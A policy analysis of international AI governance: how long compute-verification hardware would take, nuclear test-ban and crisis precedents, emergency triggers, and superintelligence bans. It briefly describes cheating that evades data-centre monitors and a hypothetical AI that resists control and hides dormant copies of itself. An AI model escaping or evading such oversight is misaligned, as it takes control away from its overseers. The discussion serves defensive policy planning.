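The most often cited estimate comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. The table compares this with other published lead times.

| Method | Published lead time | What it depends on |
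|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Almost none (MIRI) | Access to the sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Honest and willing staff |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues) | A narrow purpose and a focused effort |
| Taps on copper cables | At least a year before manufacture (nacicankaya) | Help from the makers of network chips |
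| One FlexHEG design | Under two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) | Owners then fit it to existing chips |
| New on-chip meters | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of deployment (Ansari, citing earlier work) | Leading chip companies take part |
| Hardware checks between rival states | Two years, or never (UN Scientific Advisory Board) | Which expert one asks |

The estimate of "several months" is for a device with a narrow job, while "a few years" is for a whole system that rival governments would trust. The estimate for new on-chip meters is longer, at five and a half to eight years in total, because owners have to replace their chips. Growth in computing power would help somewhat. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a meter, unmetered chips would provide only 6% of it after four years. But if all the old chips still worked,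 that 6% would equal all the AI computing power in the world when deployment began.

Scher and Thiergart seem to disagree with the Oxford researchers, Harack and colleagues, about what can be verified now. Scher and Thiergart consider many agreements verifiable even if states need them very soon, although most of the methods they describe need years of research. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. They differ mostly over how much intrusion states will accept. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues wanted methods that would work even for secret military and intelligence projects.

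States can therefore verify a crude agreement sooner than a detailed one. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a data centre has no power, but it is much harder to confirm that it only serves millions of customers and trains small models. IFP, an American think tank, concludes that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Governments that want to slow AI down while keeping its commercial benefits have the most to gain from early research on verification. Those that want a complete halt could start with less, although they would still have to find hidden sites.

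Verifying emergency measures needs more work than the headline estimate suggests. Harack and colleagues rated agreements to detect and respond to emergencies inside computer systems as unverifiable at the time and only "maybe" verifiable after five years.

Their estimates could be too cautious. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that agreements might have to cover even sensitive military uses. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the task becomes easier. Ansari also argues for a lower standard, under which equipment should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, but need not be tamper-proof. A government that breaks a seal then has to explain itself, and other governments can respond before they know exactly what it did.

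The estimates could also be too optimistic, because nobody has built any of these systems at full scale against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, identify six fairly independent layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expect that a cheat could evade the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mainly on people, such as whistleblowers and the staff they interview.

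The sources that appear to agree on "a few years" are also not independent of each other. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Scher, Brundage, Baker, Harack and Trager all took part in the discussion that informed the UN board's brief. The board still reported expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". People in a field this small can easily make the same mistake, so "a few years" is a reasonable planning assumption but a weak forecast.

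### What an early start would save

Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring hardware takes 24 months to develop, 12 to manufacture and 12 to install, and that each step can start only after the previous one is finished.

| Work finished before signature | Months from signature to a working system | If states sign in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | January 2031 |
| Development | 24 | January 2029 |
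| Development and manufacture | 12 | January 2028 |

Under the illustrative forecast used earlier, a verification system ready after four years has about a 76% chance of being in time, and one ready after a year has about a 93% chance, assuming the rest of the regime is ready too. Under the fast forecasts, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, even the one-year system would probably be too late.

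Developing verification devices in advance takes research money, but it costs less than manufacturing them in advance. It also shows whether a method fails before a treaty relies on it. Early manufacturing is riskier because data centres change their chips and cables often, so devices made for today's equipment may not fit what companies are using when a treaty arrives. A government could reduce this risk by making enough devices for a few sites, showing that they work there, and arranging for factories to produce the rest at short notice.

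Countries can also start installing monitoring equipment early, but only in their own data centres. If the United States required the equipment in new American data centres, it would have less to install after signing an agreement and could show a rival that the devices did not slow the chips down. This would shorten the whole schedule only if China did the same, because the agreement cannot start working until both countries have finished installation.

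### What has to wait

Access to foreign sites is the largest part of verification that governments cannot prepare by themselves. Inspectors outside a country cannot make a first count of its chips or learn what its normal computing work looks like. Not knowing what normal work looks like makes the monitoring software less effective, because it works best with labelled examples from the data centre it monitors.

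Building trust in the equipment also requires both sides. A country will suspect that a monitoring device placed next to its most valuable secrets is also a spying device. Harack and colleagues favour simple hardware outside the chip partly for this reason. Engineers cannot fully check the inside of an advanced chip without destroying it, but they can inspect a simpler device, or rival countries can make one together in an older factory.

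American and Chinese engineers could examine verification designs together before their governments agreed to anything, but few people in China are in a position to take part. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 specialists discussed when and how to include Chinese researchers. It reports that they found essentially no community working on treaty verification in mainland China. If Americans perfect a design alone, Beijing could distrust it for years, even if it works well.

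Governments also have to decide what they want to verify. Developers can build tools to check several possible claims, such as that a site is only running finished models or that training follows an agreed method. But Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* asks companies and governments for guidance on which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. Amodo, a hardware company, stands to benefit from more work on verification, but the problem is real, because engineers could spend two years on a device that checks the wrong rule.

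Governments can take several useful steps without foreign consent. They can record chip sales, train inspectors in their own data centres and keep AI facilities away from secret military sites, so that later inspections reveal fewer military secrets. Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres abroad. IFP expects these agencies to do much of the verification if an agreement comes before the technology for it is ready. However, an agency often can't show its evidence to other governments without revealing how it got it.

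### What exists in 2026

Amodo traces the field to a paper that researchers from industry and universities published in 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3. Six years later, by IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. Most of the promising methods have no working prototype.

The existing prototypes are small. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the declared work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of servers with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a company's own demonstration.

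Researchers are also beginning to publish measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that an H200 draws during training, inference and other work, including training hidden inside declared inference. Researchers need such data to learn how often a monitor would miss a violation or flag an honest operator. Much work remains to extend this from one chip in a laboratory to a data centre with tens of thousands.

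Agreement on design has grown. According to nacicankaya, most participants in the Berkeley workshop settled on the same minimum system. The owner of a data centre declares its work, add-on devices record what actually happens, and a separate secure cluster compares the two. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. This system has an advantage if timelines are short, because it can use chips already in place and so avoids the four years of deployment that new on-chip meters would need.

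The rest of the field is uneven. In a survey, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature, including on-chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits by itself. The methods that are ready, such as billing records and coarse power monitoring, suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

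Hardware is expensive for a small research group. IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. These are modest sums for a government or a large AI company. IFP proposes that the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry lead a consortium to fund the work, share hardware, run prize competitions and eventually build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

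In one of the competitions, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their small clusters, then win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would produce evidence of how well the equipment works against users who try to cheat, which is the evidence the field most lacks. But volunteers cannot imitate everything a major power would try, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to test the final design.

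IFP notes that no organisation currently has the job of making sure the technology is ready when governments need it. Nobody is therefore responsible for meeting schedules like the one above. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to support this kind of work, but the consortium, the shared testbeds and the verifiable data centre were still proposals when IFP wrote.

Commercial demand could pay for part of the preparation and bring in engineers before any treaty exists. Harack argues that the same tools could show customers which model is answering them and prove that a supplier has not kept their data. But customers mostly need protection from a careless or slightly dishonest supplier, so their purchases would support the simpler tools much more than the ones that have to withstand a foreign government.

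### The nuclear test ban

The best precedent is the detection of underground nuclear explosions. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether states could verify a ban on nuclear tests. They recommended a worldwide system of 160 to 170 land-based posts. Within months, new American measurements suggested that the system would perform worse than the experts had expected.

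In response, the US defence research agency, ARPA, began Project Vela in 1959 to improve the detection of nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. The project helped pay for more than 100 standard seismic stations around the world and launched its first detection satellites in October 1963, days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force. IFP and Amodo both cite Project Vela as a model for AI.

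That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which states could verify from outside each other's territory. It left out underground tests, which seemed to require on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. A ban that included underground tests took another three decades to negotiate.

From 1976, a group of government experts in Geneva designed a system for sharing seismic data, and tested it internationally in 1984 and 1991. A third test began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The formal negotiations took less than three years, compared with almost 13 for the chemical weapons talks, where negotiators had to devise much of the inspection system as they went along.

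The treaty required more than this preparation. For most of those decades the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing, and the end of the Cold War did more to change their minds than better seismometers did. But when they were ready to negotiate, diplomats had a tested design to build on, and years of trials had weakened the argument that cheating could not be detected.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Signatories nevertheless set up a preparatory commission, which has built more than 300 of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. So states can run a verification system for many years without its treaty being in force, if enough of them keep paying for it.

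The verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot be fully used yet, because members can demand an inspection at the site of a suspected explosion only once the treaty is in force. The treaty's preparatory commission has bought equipment, trained inspectors and, with the host's consent, held a full-scale exercise in Jordan in 2014. But until the treaty is in force, the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected site in a country that refuses them.

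AI verification would depend much more on that missing part. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in one country can record an explosion in another, and the same instruments are also useful for studying earthquakes. The most informative signs of a training run, however, stay inside the data centre, so a monitoring network for AI could operate before a treaty only in countries that chose to allow it.

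## Are prepared arrangements used when the moment comes?

In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council decided to send more peacekeepers. None of the nineteen governments that had promised to keep troops on standby for such missions agreed to contribute.

Preparation most easily fails when the arrangements have to be activated. A draft treaty and a network of monitors only give governments the option to act, and someone has to decide to use it under pressure, often on poor evidence. Governments can make that decision easier by agreeing beforehand what triggers the measures, who declares that the trigger has been met, and when the measures end.

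### Automatic or decided?

Some measures start automatically. If the S&P 500, the main American share index, falls 7% in a day, the exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. Bank regulation since the 2008 crisis works similarly but more slowly, as Wilkinson and colleagues note. Banks above a set score for systemic importance automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital.

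Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he prefers escalating steps that officials authorise one at a time. An adversary can adapt to a fixed rule, and the strongest steps, such as shutting down power grids, would do enormous harm. Automatic triggers therefore suit measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and a worldwide halt to frontier training meets neither condition.

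Governments can also choose a middle course in which the measures start unless they vote to stop them. Suppose two governments each independently vote to act in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms. If both must vote to act, the measures start in 64% of real emergencies and 1% of false alarms. If the measures start unless both vote to stop them, they start in 96% of real emergencies and 19% of false alarms. MIRI's draft agreement requires both votes for most decisions.

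### A capability, an incident or a political finding

A trigger can be a measured capability, such as a model passing a weapons-design test. This lets governments act before anyone is hurt, but they have to trust the test. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that AI companies publish very different thresholds and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. A dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold can then block any joint response.

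Incidents are harder to deny, but they may come too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed neither. The paper also compares the criteria with existing laws, which mostly apply only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The company usually cannot see what the thief does with the weights.

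Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, even if no one has been harmed: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. They borrowed the idea from the WHO, which requires countries to report a single case of smallpox. They would also count small incidents together when they share a cause, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. Otherwise a long series of minor escapes might never reach the threshold for escalation.

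This design is reasonable, but its test is weak because the same team wrote the criteria and judged the cases. The team rated the only case labelled as loss of control, which involved an autonomous agent, as an alert rather than a call for coordination.

The remaining choice is a political finding, in which a council or an official declares an emergency. That can cover dangers nobody foresaw when drafting the rules, but it also lets politicians avoid declaring one when they don't want to.

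These types of trigger can work together. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) suggests using "red lines" to define unacceptable risks and incident monitoring to supply the evidence for enforcing them. Whoever makes the declaration needs access to that evidence. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, stress that a trigger works only if it is clear who holds which data at each point. AI developers hold most of the data, so an international body might have to rely on data from the same company it intends to stop.

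### How strict should a trigger be?

Suppose an AI regime faces two emergencies and 50 false alarms over ten years. A strict trigger, such as confirmed deaths, is met in half of the emergencies and 2% of the false alarms. A loose trigger, such as any unexplained breach of containment, is met in 90% of the emergencies and 20% of the false alarms.

| | Strict trigger | Loose trigger |
|---|---|---|
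| Emergencies caught | 1 | 1.8 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 1 | 10 |

If a missed emergency costs M and a false alarm costs F, the loose trigger is better when

0.8M > 9F,

or when M is more than about 11 times F. If activation only sends inspectors to a data centre, F is small and the loose trigger wins easily. If activation stops every frontier company in the world, F is very large and the answer is much less clear.

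False alarms can also lead governments to ignore later ones. If they came to ignore half of all alarms, the loose trigger would catch only 0.9 emergencies, fewer than the strict one. Criticism of one alarm may also have made the WHO slower to raise another. It declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused it of exaggerating. In 2014 it didn't declare an emergency over Ebola until more than four months after Guinea reported an outbreak, though nobody can show that the earlier criticism caused the delay.

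Using two triggers avoids much of this problem. The loose one would start an inspection, and a halt would follow only if the inspectors confirmed the emergency. If they confirmed 95% of the real emergencies and wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless events, in ten years the regime would catch an average of 1.7 emergencies and impose 0.5 mistaken halts. That is better than either trigger alone. However, the danger can grow while the inspectors work, and governments must grant them a right of access beforehand.

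### How emergency powers end

A time limit is the usual protection against abuse. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's emergency recommendations expire after three months unless it renews them. But renewal can become routine. American presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency lasts 21 days. Parliament can extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, but every later extension needs the support of 60% of its members.

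A fixed end date is also risky if the emergency is an AI that resists control. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines, so lifting the restrictions before removing the threat would bring the emergency back. A rule like South Africa's could handle this by letting governments keep extending the measures, but only with broader agreement.

### What the AI proposals specify

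Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in crises, instead of limiting them to advice and research. They also want each government to create emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions, which they do not specify. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and open international channels, within limits set by courts and transparency rules.

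One international proposal is to form rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries' institutes, starting with governments that already share intelligence. That is probably the easiest way to begin, but such a team could help Britain or Japan far more readily than it could get into a Chinese data centre.

China is preparing its own system for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Chinese emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose covering prevention and monitoring by having developers state in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards they will apply at each threshold.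 They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

Their proposal is domestic, so it would not establish when Beijing should warn Washington. It could still help with an international trigger, because Chinese, European and American rules are starting to use similar thresholds. Reporting deadlines differ more. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the EU's code of practice allows two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. An international body that waited for national regulators to pass on their reports would learn of incidents even later.

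In TIME, the lawyer Jon Truby calls for a UN-backed global plan with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. His article, which the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises, also considers who could legitimately negotiate with a superintelligence on humanity's behalf. Settling who speaks would prevent governments and companies from sending conflicting messages. Giving the UN power to shut systems down is harder, because the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution and the escaped system would probably belong to a company in one of those countries.

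*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a more modest plan, meant only to provide warning. The United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation before it starts. A jointly run secretariat would receive tamper-evident records of chip use and could ask for access if the records looked wrong. The two countries would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, such as tighter inspection or a suspension of market access.

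Speed is essential to this plan. Daley says that a system that detects a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. If a run lasts 90 days and the secretariat sees the records every quarter, the run could be over before the secretariat learns of it. He wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

Daley assumes that both countries want to be warned, and admits he does not show this. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have good reason to keep its training runs secret. He also describes a loop that could stall the scheme. Each side restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and politicians use those doubts to demand more access.

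MacAskill (2026) proposes the most complete trigger in *Idea*, a short note for Forethought on governing a very fast AI transition. Technical benchmarks would indicate when an intelligence explosion was beginning, and a panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold. The United States would have promised beforehand that, if it had, the country would pause frontier development for one month and host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

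The plan has a measured signal, a named judge, a fixed consequence and an end date. A month is very little time to draft treaties, though MacAskill expects diplomats to do much of the work earlier and would allow extensions. The plan would fail if the transition took days or weeks. Its main weakness is that the United States might not keep its promise. The president in office when AI crossed the threshold might not be the one who made the promise, and no other country could force the United States to stop.

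### The record elsewhere

None of these AI arrangements has faced a real emergency. Four older ones show more about what happens after people have done the preparation.

| Arrangement | What was ready | What set it off | Time to first action | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil stocks, 1974–2022 | Stocks and a decision procedure | Wars and a hurricane | Same day to about four months | Governments did not activate sharing in 1979 |
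| Chemical weapons inspectors, Syria, 2013 | A treaty and trained inspectors | A US–Russian deal after a sarin attack | 41 days after the attack | Syria did not declare everything |
| International Health Regulations, 2020 | Reporting duties and a global alarm | A finding by the WHO's director-general | 30 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak | Many governments ignored the alarm |
| UN standby forces | An article in the UN Charter | Nothing | None | The great powers never agreed on the forces |

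#### Oil stocks

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its members now have to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The founding agreement also committed members to cut consumption and share the remaining oil if supplies to the group fell by 7%.

The procedure favoured action, because once the agency's staff made the finding, the measures would start unless members voted against them by a special majority. Each of the four steps had a 48-hour limit, so a decision could take at most eight days. Members then had 15 days to carry it out.

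The trigger failed its first big test in 1979, when the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies and the oil price more than doubled. The group's shortfall stayed below 7%, and members did not activate the general sharing system. In 1984 they agreed on a looser procedure that let them decide together to release stocks in a smaller disruption.

They used this flexible approach five times between 1991 and 2022. On 11 January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, the members approved a plan to make an extra 2.5 million barrels a day available, and activated it on 17 January, when the bombing began. In 2005 they acted four days after Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana, and in 2022 five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They took about four months to act over Libya in 2011.

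Members never used the group-wide 7% trigger in those decades. They relied instead on actual oil stocks and a habit of deciding together. Releasing oil is also popular, because it lowers prices for the deciding governments' own voters. Stopping AI development would require large sacrifices from the countries whose consent mattered most, so the oil system probably makes activating a prepared arrangement look easier than it would be for AI.

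#### Inspectors in Syria

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had employed inspectors for 16 years. This allowed inspectors to reach Damascus 17 days after the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. American engineers had begun building a transportable plant for neutralising chemical agents early that year, before they had anywhere to use it. The plant later destroyed Syria's most dangerous chemicals aboard an American ship.

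Because Syria was not a member of the convention when the attack happened, it took the threat of American air strikes and Russia's influence over the Syrian government to start this process. Russia publicly blamed the rebels for the attack and Washington blamed the government, but the two powers still agreed on a remedy. That is encouraging for AI, where governments might dispute the cause of an incident for months.

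Within a month of arriving, the inspectors confirmed that Syria had disabled its declared production equipment. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, more than four months late. But Syria had not declared everything. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible for another sarin attack. Russia, one of the great powers whose consent had started the operation, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, which weakened the follow-up.

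#### The health alarm

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to report dangerous outbreaks, and they let the WHO's director-general declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared an emergency that day, when the WHO knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China.

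The WHO took a month to declare an emergency, which was slow for a fast-spreading virus, but the declaration still came before most countries had an epidemic. Many of them did little in response, and the independent panel that later reviewed the handling of the pandemic called February 2020 a lost month. The declaration did not require countries to close venues or buy tests, because the WHO can only recommend measures. The WHO also could not send investigators to China without permission.

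Governments later amended the rules to add a second, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. The higher level is a clearer signal, but governments that ignored the first level can ignore this one too. They could also ignore any AI alert system that ends with a notification.

#### The forces that never existed

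Article 43 of the 1945 UN Charter committed members to provide troops when the Security Council called for them, on terms to be settled in later agreements. A Military Staff Committee of the five permanent members tried to work out those terms. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equal forces, while the others wanted to let each contribute the kind of forces it was best at providing. They also disagreed about the forces' size and where to station them. By 1948 the committee had given up, and no country has signed an Article 43 agreement.

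The UN Charter is the clearest example of the risk in a framework that leaves the hard part for later. It entered into force within four months of its signature, but the agreements that would have given the Security Council armed forces were never concluded.

Improvised arrangements have sometimes worked better than prepared ones. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the General Assembly asked for a plan for an emergency force on 4 November, and the first troops reached Egypt on 15 November. The UN had no standing force, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted Britain, France and Israel to withdraw. By contrast, none of the promised troops reached Rwanda. This suggests that political agreement matters more than readiness when the task is fairly simple, though inspecting secret data centres would be much harder to improvise.

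### Chatham House's comparison of three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues are more optimistic about preparation after comparing the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to rescue banks. Governments also turned the G20 into their main economic forum and replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger board.

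WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation let it coordinate the response with private companies, partly through informal contacts. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards. Very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures.

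COVID-19 is their example of failure. The WHO had no means of enforcement, countries competed for vaccines, and arguments about the virus's origin made cooperation harder. From the three cases they draw four conditions for success:

- The crisis harms all the major powers in similar ways.
- Institutions with the necessary skills already exist.
- Governments agree on what happened.
- Somebody has recognised authority to act.

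A financial crash caused by AI might meet these conditions. An AI escaping from one company's data centre probably would not, at least at first. The harm might fall mainly on one country, its rivals might blame that country, and no international body has authority to intervene.

But the conditions do not fit the other cases very well. In Syria the great powers disagreed about what had happened and suffered no similar harm, yet inspectors arrived within weeks. Katrina damaged oil production in only one IEA member, although higher prices affected all of them. Even 2008 fits imperfectly, since China's banks came through largely intact. The conditions may make action easier without being necessary for it. They are also easier to recognise afterwards than during a crisis, when officials do not yet know how far the harm will spread.

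### How much can these cases prove?

These four cases are too few to give a success rate. If we count the oil stocks and Syria as successes and the health alarm and the standby forces as failures, and assume every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the 95% range runs from about 15% to 85%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as a random sample, when people remember them because they were dramatic. Someone else could also reasonably call Syria a failure.

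The selection of cases could mislead in either direction, because arrangements that work quietly and arrangements that states abandon before they are needed both attract little attention. The cases are therefore more useful for understanding how activation can fail than for estimating how often it fails.

### Upkeep and exercises

Unlike stored oil, a plan can become useless if the emergency differs from the one it was written for. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain, where an influenza pandemic was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. A plan for an AI escaping onto rented servers might fail in the same way if the real emergency began with a stolen model.

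Mengesha and colleagues suggest preparing abilities that are useful in many emergencies, such as bringing the right agencies together and acting jointly with other countries. As a trial, they rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against a range of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so one gap could ruin the response. They call the result tentative because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had planned to, with at most two people rating each. If it holds up, a government that prepared nine-tenths of what it needed might get much less than nine-tenths of the benefit.

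Exercises can find such gaps, and the IEA runs them regularly. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises for AI, including practice in explaining a crisis to the public. But an exercise helps only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals. British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but had not carried out most of its recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

### The consent of the great powers

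American and Chinese consent will decide whether most of these AI plans can work. The two governments have taken one small step. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue that was to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American statement calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for AI in general, while the Chinese version says AI.

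The U.S.-China alert channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That position allows for a warning channel but not for an international body that could halt an American training run.

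Setting up a channel also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a hotline in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Operators of the older hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour to check that the equipment worked. Besides such tests, an AI channel would need a rule, agreed in advance, about who must answer, how soon, and what information they must give.

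## What can be done if preparation also comes too late?

If dangerous AI is only one to three years away, there is probably too little time to set up a new inspectorate, and governments would have to rely on powers that they or the AI companies already have.

Most of these powers can only buy time. A slowdown that starts today and cuts progress to a fraction r of its current pace stretches the remaining T years to T/r. A regime that takes four years to build, begun on the same day, is in time only if

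T / r ≥ 4, that is, r ≤ T / 4.

Developers would have to cut their pace by a quarter if three years were left, by half if two were left, and by three quarters if one were left. Each year of delay therefore makes the necessary slowdown harder to accept.

### Banning superintelligence now

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to stop all progress towards superintelligence because he thinks research alone cannot remove the danger. In his June essay in Persuasion, he argues that engineers barely understand the systems they train and that research on controlling AI is falling further behind. Even if one scientist found a solution, he adds, nothing would stop another company or country from building an unsafe system first.

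He thinks they could enforce a ban because AI depends on a few suppliers in friendly countries. Besides TSMC, these include the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia, which designs most of those chips. The Federation of American Scientists has also used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

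The idea has support beyond AI specialists. In October 2025, more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a ban that would last until the technology is reliably safe and has public support (RTHK, *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race*, 2025). After the summer's incidents, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

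The hardest problem is that a ban meant to buy time for an agreement needs an agreement too. Miotti concedes that this is a "tall order" but argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. That is true only if governments share his view of the danger, and he admits that most policymakers don't yet take that danger seriously. A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence may see it as a decisive advantage.

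Miotti also points out that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and it let five countries keep their weapons. An AI ban would have to come much sooner and also bind the countries leading in AI.

States have sometimes agreed on a partial ban quickly. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in about ten days, but only after five years of discussion and after agreeing to leave out underground tests. France and China never joined, and China tested its first bomb a year later.

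A quick ban on AI would probably have a similar gap. It could cover what outsiders can see, such as new giant data centres, but it would miss research on algorithms. At the usual rate of improvement, threefold a year, three years of this research would make existing chips 27 times as productive, though a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the research.

Governments could also halt AI development without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, with no treaty or inspectors, while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva. The halt lasted almost three years, about as long as negotiating an AI regime might take, but the diplomats did not reach an agreement in that time. The Soviet Union had kept its testing programme ready throughout. At the end of August 1961 it announced that it would resume testing, and within days it began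 a series of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Companies that kept buying chips during an AI ban could restart in the same way.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could reach a deal sooner than the whole world, and other countries could join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed roughly this path. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later. Even two countries can be slow to agree, though. The first Soviet–American talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972.

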